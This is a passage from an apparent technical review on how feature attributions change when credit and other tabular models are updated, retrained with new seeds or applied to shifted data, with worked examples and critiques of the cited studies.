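Hemmat and Fatemi applied Δφ to 45 pairs of models, using five types of model on three datasets, with three changes of settings for each type. The datasets were Breast Cancer (569 records, 30 features), Wine (178 records, 13 features) and Digits (1,797 small images, 64 pixels each). They calculated attributions by occlusion, with baselines taken from the training data.

Besides the size of Δφ and the agreement between rankings, they used two measures that relate Δφ to the change in output, Δf(x) = f_B(x) − f_A(x):

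- **Delta Conservation Error** is the average of |Σ Δφⱼ(x) − Δf(x)|. It is 0 when the changes in attribution sum to the change in output.
- **Behaviour–Attribution Coupling** is the correlation, across inputs, between Σ|Δφⱼ(x)| and |Δf(x)|. It is high when attributions change most for the inputs whose outputs change most.

In the example at the start of this section, the conservation error is 0. Suppose instead that version B returned 2x₁x₂. At (1, 1) its output would still be 2, but occlusion would give each feature the full 2 points. The changes would be 0 and +2, so the error would be 2.

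| Model type | Average size of Δφ | Conservation error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

The largest change, 78.55, came from limiting the depth of a random forest's trees to five on Breast Cancer, with a coupling of 0.94. On the same dataset, changing a support vector machine's kernel (the function that measures how similar two inputs are) gave a coupling of 0.998. Raising the number of neighbours from 5 to 10 on Digits changed attributions by 65.81, with a coupling of only 0.28. Deeper gradient-boosted trees on Breast Cancer produced the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.357.

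In five pairs, the conservation error was exactly 0 and the top ten features were identical. Hemmat and Fatemi call these changes cosmetic and conclude that their measures distinguish harmless updates from ones that change what a model relies on.

However, the two models in each of those five pairs were almost certainly identical. Three pairs differed only in the routine that searches for nearest neighbours, and either routine finds the same neighbours. In the fourth, a setting of the support vector machine changed from "scale" to "auto". According to the documentation of scikit-learn, the library they used, these options differ only by a factor equal to the variance of the data. Hemmat and Fatemi had standardised the data to a variance of 1, so the two settings were equivalent. In the fifth, the number of features a forest considers at each split changed from the square root of the total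 to its base-2 logarithm. For Wine's 13 features these are 3.6 and 3.7, which both round down to 3. The zeros confirm that the code subtracts correctly, but they do not show how Δφ responds to a small, real change.

The more serious gap is that every model used the same random seed, 42, so the results don't show how much attributions change by chance. On the Wine dataset, increasing a forest from 100 to 300 trees changed attributions by 29.76, while limiting its depth changed them by only 10.93. The extra trees add more random draws and alter no other setting. Without forests trained on other seeds, nobody can tell how much of either change the setting caused.

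The output scale may explain why forests have the largest changes in the table. Hemmat and Fatemi score forests and nearest neighbours in log-odds, and the other types by the model's own decision score. When all 100 trees agree, the log-odds are about 20.7, and only a small constant in the formula keeps them from being infinite. If one tree votes differently, they are 4.6, so a single vote can move the score by about 16 points. The sizes of the changes are therefore not comparable across model types. All nine support vector machine comparisons, including those with a new kernel, add up to about 20, which is less than the change from adding trees to the forest on the Wine dataset.

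For forests, the conservation error is also more than half the size of Δφ, so the attributions do not add up to the change in output. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest switching to a method such as Integrated Gradients when this happens. But forests lack the gradients that method needs, and even with it, the error would still include any change in the baseline output.

High coupling is weaker evidence than it seems. Occlusion subtracts from the same output f(x) for every feature, so any change in f(x) contributes to every feature's Δφ and raises the coupling. Correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so even negligible changes can be tightly coupled. On Wine, the switch from "scale" to "auto" had a coupling of 0.956, although the two models should differ by no more than rounding error.

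Measures based on ten features mean little on a dataset with only 13. Any two top-10 lists must share at least seven features, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.54. The ten largest changes must make up at least 77% of the total change. Hemmat and Fatemi report a share of about 100% on the Wine dataset as evidence of focused updates, but this only shows that the three least affected features hardly changed.

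Delta-Audit finds updates that deserve a closer look, with little computation. For example, it marks an update as risky if coupling is below 0.2 and Δφ is medium or large. Hemmat and Fatemi say such thresholds are not universal, and a lender would need to set its own from repeated training runs.

### Intersecting the rules of two versions

A rejected applicant can use rules, but not attributions, to check whether the advice she received from version A still works under version B. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that turns each path through a decision tree into a set of inequalities. To compare two trees, the tool combines their inequalities and checks whether any input satisfies all of them.

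In a toy example, version A gives a positive result when x₁ + x₂ is at least 5, and version B when it is at least 6. Suppose an applicant has a value of 2 for both features and cannot change x₁. Version A requires an x₂ of at least 3, but satisfying both versions requires at least 4. If she raised x₂ to 3.5 on the lender's advice, she would get a positive result from version A but not from version B after the update.

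They also simulated retraining by splitting the Adult census data into two halves and training a small tree on each. For a 61-year-old man, both trees predicted an income of at most $50,000. The tool then searched for capital gains that would change the prediction, while keeping his race, sex and type of employer fixed and not lowering his age or education.

| Tree | Capital gains that change the prediction |
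|---|---|
| First half | Above 5,095.5 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5 |
| Second half | Above 5,119.0 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,073.5 |
| Both | Same as the second half |

A capital gain of 5,100 would therefore change the first tree's prediction but not the second's. This is more specific than a Δφ for capital gain because it identifies which advice no longer works. An analyst still has to count how many people fall between the two limits. Because both halves come from one dataset, the example shows how to detect a change in the rules but not how much rules change over time.

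For a forest or neural network, the tool needs a surrogate tree for each version, and some differences between the surrogates will come from their own errors. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) avoids separate surrogates by learning rules that predict where the two models' outputs differ. The method needs only the outputs, but the rules are still an approximation, and they don't cover cases like the input (1, 1), where the reasons change and the prediction stays the same.

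### Separating the update from everything else

When a lender's new model produces different explanations, the cause may be the update, the random seed, a different set of applicants or noise in the explanation method. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes one score for the average change in attributions across successive checkpoints or retraining runs with different seeds. Such a score shows how much explanations vary, but it cannot tell the lender why. The following procedure can:

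1. **Keep the measurement the same.** Let only the model differ, as in the first section, and include applicants whose decision changed. Müller and colleagues compared only inputs on which both models agreed, which would exclude the people most affected by an update.
2. **Measure the noise of the method.** Explain each version at least five times with fresh samples, and increase the number of samples until repeated runs agree closely. Check the two versions separately.
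3. **Measure the effect of the seed.** Retrain version A several times on its original data with new seeds, and do the same for version B on its own data.
4. **Compare the two groups of models.** The update has a detectable effect if models from different groups differ more than models from the same group.
5. **Change the population last.** Explain both versions on last year's applicants and on this year's.

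Steps 2 and 3 are both necessary. Hwang and colleagues found that, on datasets of 392 and 988 people, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on two datasets of about 45,000, rerunning SHAP caused more.

Suppose, after step 2, income's attribution for one applicant is 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 in five models trained like version A, and 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 in five trained like version B. The averages are 17 and 21, so the update adds about 4 points, with a standard error of about 1. A lender that compared only one model from each group could have found any change from 0 to 8. If it had deployed the models with attributions of 15 and 23, the applicant's attribution would really have changed by 8, but only about half of that would be a typical effect of the update.

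This comparison matters even more for distances, because they are never negative and noise makes them larger. A simple correction is to subtract the average distance between models from the same group from the average distance between models from different groups.

Step 5 matters for global importance, which depends on who is in the population. Suppose the mean absolute SHAP value of income is as follows:

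| | Last year's applicants | This year's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Version B | 5.5 | 6.8 |

A dashboard that showed version A last year and version B this year would show a rise of 1.8. The new model accounts for 0.5 of this when measured on last year's applicants and 0.8 when measured on this year's, so most of the rise would have happened without the update. A Shapley value averages the two measurements, attributing 0.65 to the model and 1.15 to the change in applicants.

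The full procedure can take a lot of computation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once. With five seeds, two versions and five runs each, the lender would need about 50 days on the same processor, plus time for retraining. Using a random sample of 180 borrowers would reduce the 50 days to about one.

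## Retraining on the same data with a different random seed

A lender that retrains version A on the same records with a new seed usually gets a model that predicts about as well as the old one. The explanation can still change, because the data often don't determine which of several related features a model should use.

Suppose the outcome is income + deposits + noise, where deposits are the monthly payments into an applicant's bank account. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.98, and the noise has a variance of 1. The table compares three linear models. Reliance here is permutation importance, measured in squared error.

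| Model | Squared error | Reliance on income | Reliance on deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| income + deposits | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × income | 1.04 | 7.92 | 0 |
| 2 × deposits | 1.04 | 0 | 7.92 |

The last two models each ignore a feature that affects the outcome, but their error is only 4% higher because each feature can replace the other. If the features were uncorrelated, these models would have an error of 3. Moving a weight of δ from one feature to the other adds 2(1 − ρ)δ² to the error, where ρ is the correlation between the features. As ρ approaches 1, this increase approaches zero, and the random steps in training can determine which feature a flexible model uses.

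### The set of good models

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to the best available:

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Here F is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear models, L is the loss on the dataset, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and ε is the tolerance. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) makes the tolerance proportional instead, so a model qualifies if its loss is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest loss. The two definitions coincide in the example because the lowest error is 1. With ε = 0.05 all three models belong to the set, and with ε = 0.03 only the first does, but the data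 don't determine which tolerance is right.

The Rashomon set also contains models that a given training procedure would rarely or never produce, so its size is a poor guide to how much a new seed will change the model. In experiments on neural networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that shuffling the data and randomly switching off units generally gave larger Rashomon sets, but fairly consistent predictions and explanations. Agreement in predictions did not guarantee agreement in explanations.

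### A range, a cloud or a distribution

If many models are equally good, an analyst can report a feature's importance across all of them. The simplest way is model class reliance, proposed by Aaron Fisher and colleagues, which gives the lowest and highest reliance on a feature within the Rashomon set. In the example with ε = 0.05, reliance on income ranges from about 0 to at least 7.92, so a good model can rely on income heavily or hardly at all.

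Deposits have the same range. No good model ignores both features, but the two ranges alone don't show this. Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud does, because it plots each model in the set as one point, with one coordinate per feature. The three models above are the points (2, 2), (7.92, 0) and (0, 7.92). The cloud slopes downwards, so a model that relies less on one feature must rely more on the other. An upward slope would mean that one feature matters only when the other does.

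The whole variable importance cloud can't be plotted for more than three features, so Dong and Rudin plot it two features at a time. For linear models with uncorrelated features, the cloud is an ellipsoid, and they derive its centre and width from the covariances. Correlation between features distorts this shape, and in that case they approximate it.

Both summaries describe one dataset and can change greatly if the records change slightly. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 resamples from an artificial dataset of 124 records and computed the Rashomon set for each. The sets ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand. In one resample, reliance on a feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which made the feature look essential.

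Their Rashomon Importance Distribution averages over the resamples:

RIDⱼ(k) = (1/B) × Σ_b (share of models in R_b whose importance for feature j is at most k),

where R_b is the Rashomon set of resample b and B is the number of resamples. Suppose one resample has 10 good models, 4 of which give income an importance of at most 0.1, and another has 10,000, of which 1,000 do. The distribution at 0.1 is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. Pooling all the models would give 0.10, because the second resample would swamp the first. From the full distribution an analyst can read off an average, a median or an interval, none of which a bare range provides.

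Donnelly and colleagues connect this distribution to the process that generated the data by assuming that models whose losses are close to those of the true process also have importance scores close to the true ones. With highly correlated features, the losses may have to be very close for the scores to be close. In the example, the model 2 × income has an error within 4% of the best but relies on income almost four times as much as the true formula does.

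### No single ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether one ranked list of features could serve all the good models. They set three conditions:

- The list is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever that model gives j the higher importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for any two features, it puts one above the other.

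Their theorem states that no list can meet all three conditions if the models have what they call the Rashomon property. This means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model f gives j the higher importance and some model f′ gives k the higher importance. The proof is short:

1. Take two such features and the models f and f′.
2. A complete list must put one of the features first, say j above k.
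3. A stable list must keep that order for f′.
4. But a list that is faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

The theorem assumes two models that disagree about a pair of features, and it follows almost directly that no single list agrees with both. None of the four steps uses correlation. Completeness isn't needed either, because a list faithful to both f and f′ would already have to put each feature above the other. Caraker and colleagues present ties as a solution, but a tie fails their own definition of faithfulness. Their "pick two" reading works only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful list is one that never contradicts the model.

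The assumption can hold when swapping income and deposits in every record would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model relies more on income, feeding it deposits in place of income and income in place of deposits gives a second model with the same average error and the two importance scores swapped. If the training procedure treats the two columns alike and never gives them exactly equal scores, each order is equally likely, and two independently trained models disagree about the order half of the time. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified that the theorem follows from the Rashomon property alone, but this verification does not establish whether a lender's data have this symmetry.

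Real features are rarely interchangeable. Suppose the gap between two features' importance scores is roughly normally distributed across seeds, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of models that reverse the usual order is then about Φ(−|μ|/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the average gap equals the standard deviation, about 16% of models reverse the order. The flip rate, which is the share of model pairs that disagree on the order, is then 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%.

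Caraker and colleagues checked this formula on 1,325 correlated pairs of features from six datasets. It worked well when the average gap was at least half the standard deviation. For the 674 pairs with smaller gaps, it predicted that 40% of models would reverse the order, but only 18% did.

High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and the researchers found no unstable pairs. It is less clear how much two features' effects must differ for their ranking to be stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true effects, one simulation in the paper gave a flip rate of 48% and another gave zero.

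### Why boosting picks a favourite

Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, builds trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. Suppose the random sample of rows for the first tree makes income look slightly more useful than deposits. The tree splits on income and removes the part of the outcome that income explains, including most of what deposits could have explained. Splitting on deposits then reduces the error less in later trees.

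Caraker and colleagues turn this into a formula. Once income is known, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in deposits is new information. If income keeps its full predictive strength in every later tree and deposits keep only that fraction, income gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits. The table compares this prediction with XGBoost models trained on artificial data with groups of five correlated features.

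| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One-split trees | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

Credit does concentrate, but at high correlations it concentrates far less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that splitting on income also uses up some of income's own signal, which gives deposits a better chance in the next tree. The researchers correct the formula for this because a single split captures only about 60% of a feature's signal. The corrected formula fits one-split trees well, but at depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation.

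A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), provides better evidence for the role of sequence. One long boosted model had the least reproducible attributions of any method tested. It had as many trees in total as a collection of independently trained models, so the number of trees cannot explain the difference in reproducibility.

A random forest grows each tree separately on its own resample of the records, so a choice made in one tree doesn't affect later trees. If each of 400 trees split on either income or deposits at random, each feature would be used in 200 trees, give or take 10. The ratio of the two counts approaches 1 as the forest grows.

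Still, sharing credit evenly doesn't stabilise the ranking. With 203 trees for income and 197 for deposits, income ranks first, but a new seed could easily reverse the order. For interchangeable features the flip rate is still one half, but a flip now reflects a tiny difference in attribution instead of a large one. Caraker and colleagues did not test their forest result on data.

### How often rankings flip

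To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked features by mean absolute SHAP on a fixed set of records and looked only at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. With three models in the minority, the order differs in 51 of the 190 pairs of models, a flip rate of 27%. At least one pair of features was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68%.

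A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair near the bottom of the list, so the survey does not support the statement in the paper's introduction that the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets. On German credit data, for example, the pair the researchers singled out was the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone, neither of which was among the top four features. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could cross the threshold. The share with an unstable pair was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

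Unstable pairs are clearly common in these datasets, but the true share could be higher or lower than 68%. Caraker and colleagues call that figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair right at the threshold, but chance can also push stable pairs over it. By their own calculation, a pair on which only 5% of models truly differ from the majority has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. With 30 independent pairs like this, at least one would cross the threshold 90% of the time.

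They examined the Breast Cancer dataset more closely, using 50 models and all 435 pairs of its 30 features. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance (0.940 and 0.901), and their order flipped 48% of the time. Overall, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable when each seed also drew a new training-test split, compared with 102 (23%) when the split was fixed.

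The number of unstable pairs fell by more than a third when only the seed varied. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test records, but the first experiment also changed the training records, so part of the difference could come from the effect of new data on the models. The two counts may also use different definitions of the flip rate. The highest flip rate with fixed records was 0.51, which is possible if the rate is the share of disagreeing pairs among 50 models, but not if it is the share of models in the minority, which cannot exceed 0.5. The highest rate in the first experiment was 0.500, which fits the minority share. If the definitions do differ, the threshold for instability was easier to reach in the experiment with fixed records, and the real drop was larger than 14 percentage points.

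A new seed can also change nothing. When XGBoost used every row and every feature for each tree, as it does by default, all 50 models gave identical rankings. A lender that keeps these defaults and changes only the seed may therefore get the same model back and wrongly conclude that its explanations are stable.

Neural networks, which always start from random weights, varied more. Across 20 networks trained on the Breast Cancer data, 87% of pairs were unstable.

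Retraining can change the reason given in a loan applicant's refusal letter. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and compared the main reason each gave for a refusal. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models.

### The top of the list and the rest

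Whether a model counts as stable can depend on how much of its feature ranking is considered. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six types of model to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. They used 5,964 shipments with 47 features and trained each type with 20 seeds, which gave 190 pairs of rankings per type.

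Over the full list of features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.917 between seeds. Gradient boosting and random forests averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. For the five most important features, however, gradient boosting and random forests were more stable than any other model, with average top-5 overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76. The least stable neural network had an overlap of 0.38.

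Most of the 47 features are yes-or-no indicators, such as those for destination country, and many contribute almost nothing to the tree ensembles. The ranking of these weak features is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation over the full list without affecting the top five. Anyone who acts on the top features would prefer the tree ensembles here. The forest's top five were no more stable than gradient boosting's, so the forest gained no visible advantage from spreading credit evenly.

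As in the first Breast Cancer experiment, each seed in this study also changed which records were used for training and testing, so the figures include more than the effect of the seed. The researchers also compared different types of model and found an average top-5 overlap of only 0.44. They call this the Rashomon effect, but the models' accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because the weaker models learned less.

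Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, come closer to isolating the seed's effect. They trained neural networks to recognise influenza infection from the proteins, fats and other small molecules in human lung cells. Runs with the same settings differed only in their starting weights and in which units were randomly switched off during training.

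Even the proteins with the best average rank sometimes dropped from the top 1% in one run to the middle of the list in another. A laboratory that trained only one network could spend months studying a protein that would have ranked much lower with a different seed. The dataset had only 60 samples but thousands of proteins, so a network could fit it in many ways. A lender with 100,000 applicants and 20 features should expect less variation.

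Small decision trees allow a more systematic check because a computer can list the good ones instead of sampling them with different seeds. More than a trillion trees are possible with ten features and a depth of four, so the algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) lists the good ones from best to worst, and an analyst can stop at any point.

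The researchers measured a feature's importance by how much the losses of the best trees rose without that feature. They then compared the feature ranking based on the best 10,000 trees with rankings based on fewer trees, using 20 resamples of each of 29 datasets.

| Agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap of at least 0.8 | 19 datasets | 26 datasets |
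| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.7 | 5 datasets | 17 datasets |

The overlap threshold is strict, since two top-5 lists that differ in one feature have an overlap of only 0.67. On most datasets, then, the best tree was enough to find the leading features, but it rarely gave the same full ranking. This result is more reassuring than the neural network results but narrower in scope, because Arslan and colleagues compared summaries of large and small sets of trees. Two individual trees from the same set could differ much more.

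### Is only the choice of model arbitrary?

A defender of SHAP can reply that it describes each of these models correctly and that only the choice between them is arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues agree, writing that their result is not a criticism of SHAP and that a ranking that can't be replicated may still be right about the model it came from.

The freight study supports the reply by showing that models with different rankings were using different features. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top five SHAP features with their average values, the predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 when they replaced five random features.

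The reply is weaker when a program only estimates the SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs on one fixed model can rank different features first. In the Breast Cancer experiment, however, estimation noise caused only a small part of the instability. Rerunning the explanation of one network made 11% of pairs unstable, or 4% with a larger reference population, while training new networks made 87% unstable.

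If the estimates are accurate, the reply is right about claims that concern only the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that an audit for proxy discrimination has the reliability of a coin flip. Suppose the deployed model relies on postcode, which is correlated with race, and a model retrained with another seed would have relied on income. An auditor who reports the use of postcode is still right about the model that is scoring people. Her finding would be unreliable only if she presented it as a fact about every model the lender might train on those data.

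Many users do make that wider kind of claim. Biologists who rank molecules want to learn about infection, not about one network, so a ranking that changes with the seed is a poor guide for them even if every SHAP value is exact. They need to look at many models, for example by averaging their attributions, and report features as tied when the order keeps changing.

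## Retraining on new data

Between updates, a lender's model stays fixed while its applicants change, so last year's global explanation may no longer describe how the model scores current applicants. Suppose a marketing campaign attracts many first-time borrowers. The model still gives the same score for the same input, but a short credit history now lowers far more of the scores.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a way to detect such changes:

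1. Train the model on the old data and freeze it.
2. Compute attributions, such as SHAP values, for old records that were not in the training data.
3. Compute attributions for the new records with the same model.
4. Label each record's attributions "old" or "new", and train a classifier to predict the label from the attributions.
5. Measure the classifier's AUC on held-out records. This is the probability that it rates a random new record as more likely to be new than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means that it cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can.
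6. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, explain the classifier itself to find out which features' attributions have changed.

None of these steps requires true outcomes.

Monitoring the inputs directly can cause false alarms, because a feature may change a lot even though the model ignores it. Monitoring the predictions can miss changes that cancel out. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns x₁ + x₂. In the old data x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but x₁ now contributes 1 more on average and x₂ contributes 1 less. Their detector, which compares feature attributions on the old and new data, finds this shift only if both sets of attributions use the same reference population, because recomputing the reference from the new data would hide it.

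An earlier version of the paper, by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), includes a test with 50,000 old and 50,000 new records. The outcome was x₁·x₂ plus noise, and the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 0.2. Comparing each feature separately showed no significant difference between the old and new data (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the p-values for the attributions were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The attributions changed because each is roughly half the product x₁x₂, and the average product rises with the correlation. The average prediction rises too, so monitoring the predictions would also have detected the change in this test.

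In another simulation, the detector was more sensitive to changes in correlation than classifiers that used the inputs or the predictions. The simulation used logistic regression, which cannot detect a change in the correlation between two raw inputs if their averages stay the same. The attributions already contain the product of the two inputs. A more flexible classifier could learn that product from the raw inputs, so it might have narrowed the gap.

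The researchers also trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and applied it to data from 2018. Attributions shifted least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This ranking is plausible, but it does not show where the predictions became less accurate.

### When only the outcomes change

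Suppose the applicants stay the same, but interest rates rise and people with large debts begin to default more often. The lender's scores are now wrong, but the attributions depend only on the inputs and the frozen model, so they do not change and the detector's AUC stays at 0.5. This kind of change is called concept shift, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect it without new outcomes.

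Once outcomes are available, an analyst can fit a second model to them and compare the two models' attributions for the same inputs. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) simulated an outcome that changed from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂². Statistical tests found no difference in the distributions of the inputs, the outcomes or the predictions, but the attributions differed. The second model is in effect a version B, so the analyst must again allow for the effect of the seed. Hemmat and Fatemi also distinguish monitoring one model's explanations from measuring how reliance on features changes when the model itself changes.

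### A bound on the change

Meyer and colleagues asked in 2023 how much an explanation can change when a lender updates its model on slightly different data. In their theory, version B starts from the parameters of version A, written θ_A, and trains on the new data until its loss stops falling. The explanation is the gradient. The first step limits how far the parameters can move:

‖θ_B − θ_A‖ ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C.

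- d is the distance between the datasets. To calculate it, pair each old record with a new one so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
- L is the sensitivity of version A, the most it can change per unit of change in its input.
- γ is the weight decay, which sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters during training.
- C is a small constant that depends on the problem.

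The loss on the new data can be pictured as a bowl with version B at the bottom. Because of the weight decay, a model at distance r from the bottom has a loss at least γr² higher. Version A fitted the old data well, and the records have moved by a total of d, so its loss on the new data is at most about L × d. Therefore γr² is also at most about L × d, which gives the square root in the formula and means that quadrupling the weight decay halves the bound.

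The second step converts movement of the parameters into a change in the explanation:

average change in gradient ≤ K × ‖θ_B − θ_A‖.

Here K is the average sensitivity of the gradient to the parameters along the straight line from θ_A to θ_B. Meyer and colleagues derive a limit on K for networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. The limit grows with the size of the parameters and the curvature of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. It does not cover the popular ReLU activation, because ReLU has a sharp corner. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU.

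The theory therefore predicts more stable gradients when the data shift is small, version A is not very sensitive, the weight decay is strong and the activation function is smooth.

The proof of the first step assumes that the loss includes weight decay, that it is quadratic near the solution, and that training on a given dataset always reaches one unique minimum. Real neural networks violate the last assumption, since a new seed usually leads to different parameters. The distance d also compares only inputs. If the same applicants began to default for different reasons, d would be zero and the constant C, described as small, would have to account for the whole change. Meyer and colleagues intend the bounds as a guide to which training choices matter, not as numerical estimates, so the support for those choices comes from the experiments.

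### What happened to real networks

They trained networks with five layers of 50 units on three datasets:

- WHO has 2,928 records and 18 features, and the task is to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median.
- HELOC has 9,871 loan applications and 23 features.
- Adult has 32,561 people and, in this version, only six features.

For the WHO dataset, the original models used data from before 2012 and the updated models used data from all years. For the other two datasets, the researchers simulated a shift by adding random noise to every training record. The table gives the average change in the gradient on WHO.

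| Activation and weight decay | After fine-tuning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0 | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Softplus (slightly rounded), 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Softplus (more rounded), 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Both predictions held. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.01 cut the gradient change after fine-tuning by 95%, and a smoother activation cut it by less. The two columns are not strictly comparable because the fine-tuning experiments trained the original networks for longer.

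Part of the drop may only reflect scale, because weight decay shrinks the parameters and tends to shrink the gradients with them. If every gradient became ten times smaller, so would the change between versions, even if the ranking of features was no more stable. Comparing the top five features avoids this problem because it ignores scale. Meyer and colleagues found that stronger weight decay and smoother activations improved stability on that measure too.

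How far the parameters moved poorly predicted how much the explanations changed. With ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the parameters moved more than twice as far during retraining (3.50) as during fine-tuning (1.53), but the gradients changed only slightly more. Two networks can have very different parameters and still compute similar functions for realistic inputs.

The explanation method made a larger difference than any of this. The next table gives the share of test records for which the original and retrained networks had the same top five features, in any order, with the same signs. All networks used ReLU with a weight decay of 0.001. LIME fits a linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of an input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies.

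| Method | WHO | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3% | 1% | 38% |
| LIME | 6% | 7% | 84% |
| KernelSHAP | 5% | 9% | 32% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 90% | 94% |

In the HELOC data, an applicant's top five features from plain gradients almost never stayed the same after retraining. This test is strict because one replaced feature counts as a failure. On average, 55% of the top five features from plain gradients and 70% of those from KernelSHAP stayed in the top five with the same sign. The KernelSHAP figures also include the method's own sampling noise. The high scores on Adult mean less because any two lists of five features chosen from six must share at least four.

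These results probably overstate the stability that a lender would see. Each retrained network had the same starting parameters as the original, because Meyer and colleagues knew from earlier work that a new seed changes attributions. A lender that changes both the data and the seed should expect more disagreement. On the other hand, adding noise to every record is artificial, since a real update mostly adds recent records and drops old ones.

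Longer training, higher learning rates and smaller batches also reduced stability. On HELOC, a retrained network was most similar to the original after about 20 passes through the data, whether the original had trained for 20 passes or 60. Further training made it less similar.

### Stable because it is smooth

The experiments behind SmoothGrad's 90% measured only whether explanations stayed the same, not whether they were right, so the figure alone is not a strong reason to use it. A toy example shows how an explanation can stay the same without being right. Suppose version A of a model returns x + 0.1 sin(20x) and version B returns x − 0.1 sin(20x). Their predictions never differ by more than 0.2. At x = 0, the gradient is 3 in version A and −1 in version B, so the plain gradient changes sign. SmoothGrad, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, gives almost exactly 1 for both.

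The smoothed value reflects the overall trend, which may be what an applicant needs if she plans to raise her income by thousands of dollars. But it is wrong for small changes, because a slight increase in x from zero lowers the output of version B. It also hides a real difference between the versions. With enough noise, every applicant would get nearly the same explanation, which would be very stable but no longer local. Baniecki and colleagues raised a similar objection to accumulated local effects.

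*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) supports the same caution with heatmaps from image classifiers for clinical use. It compares explanations after 8 and 19 passes through the data during fine-tuning, using only cases that the models classified correctly. The architecture that looked most stable depended on the attribution method. A lender that measures stability with a single method therefore can't tell whether the explanations are stable because the model is stable or because the method is insensitive.

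### Do the changes add up?

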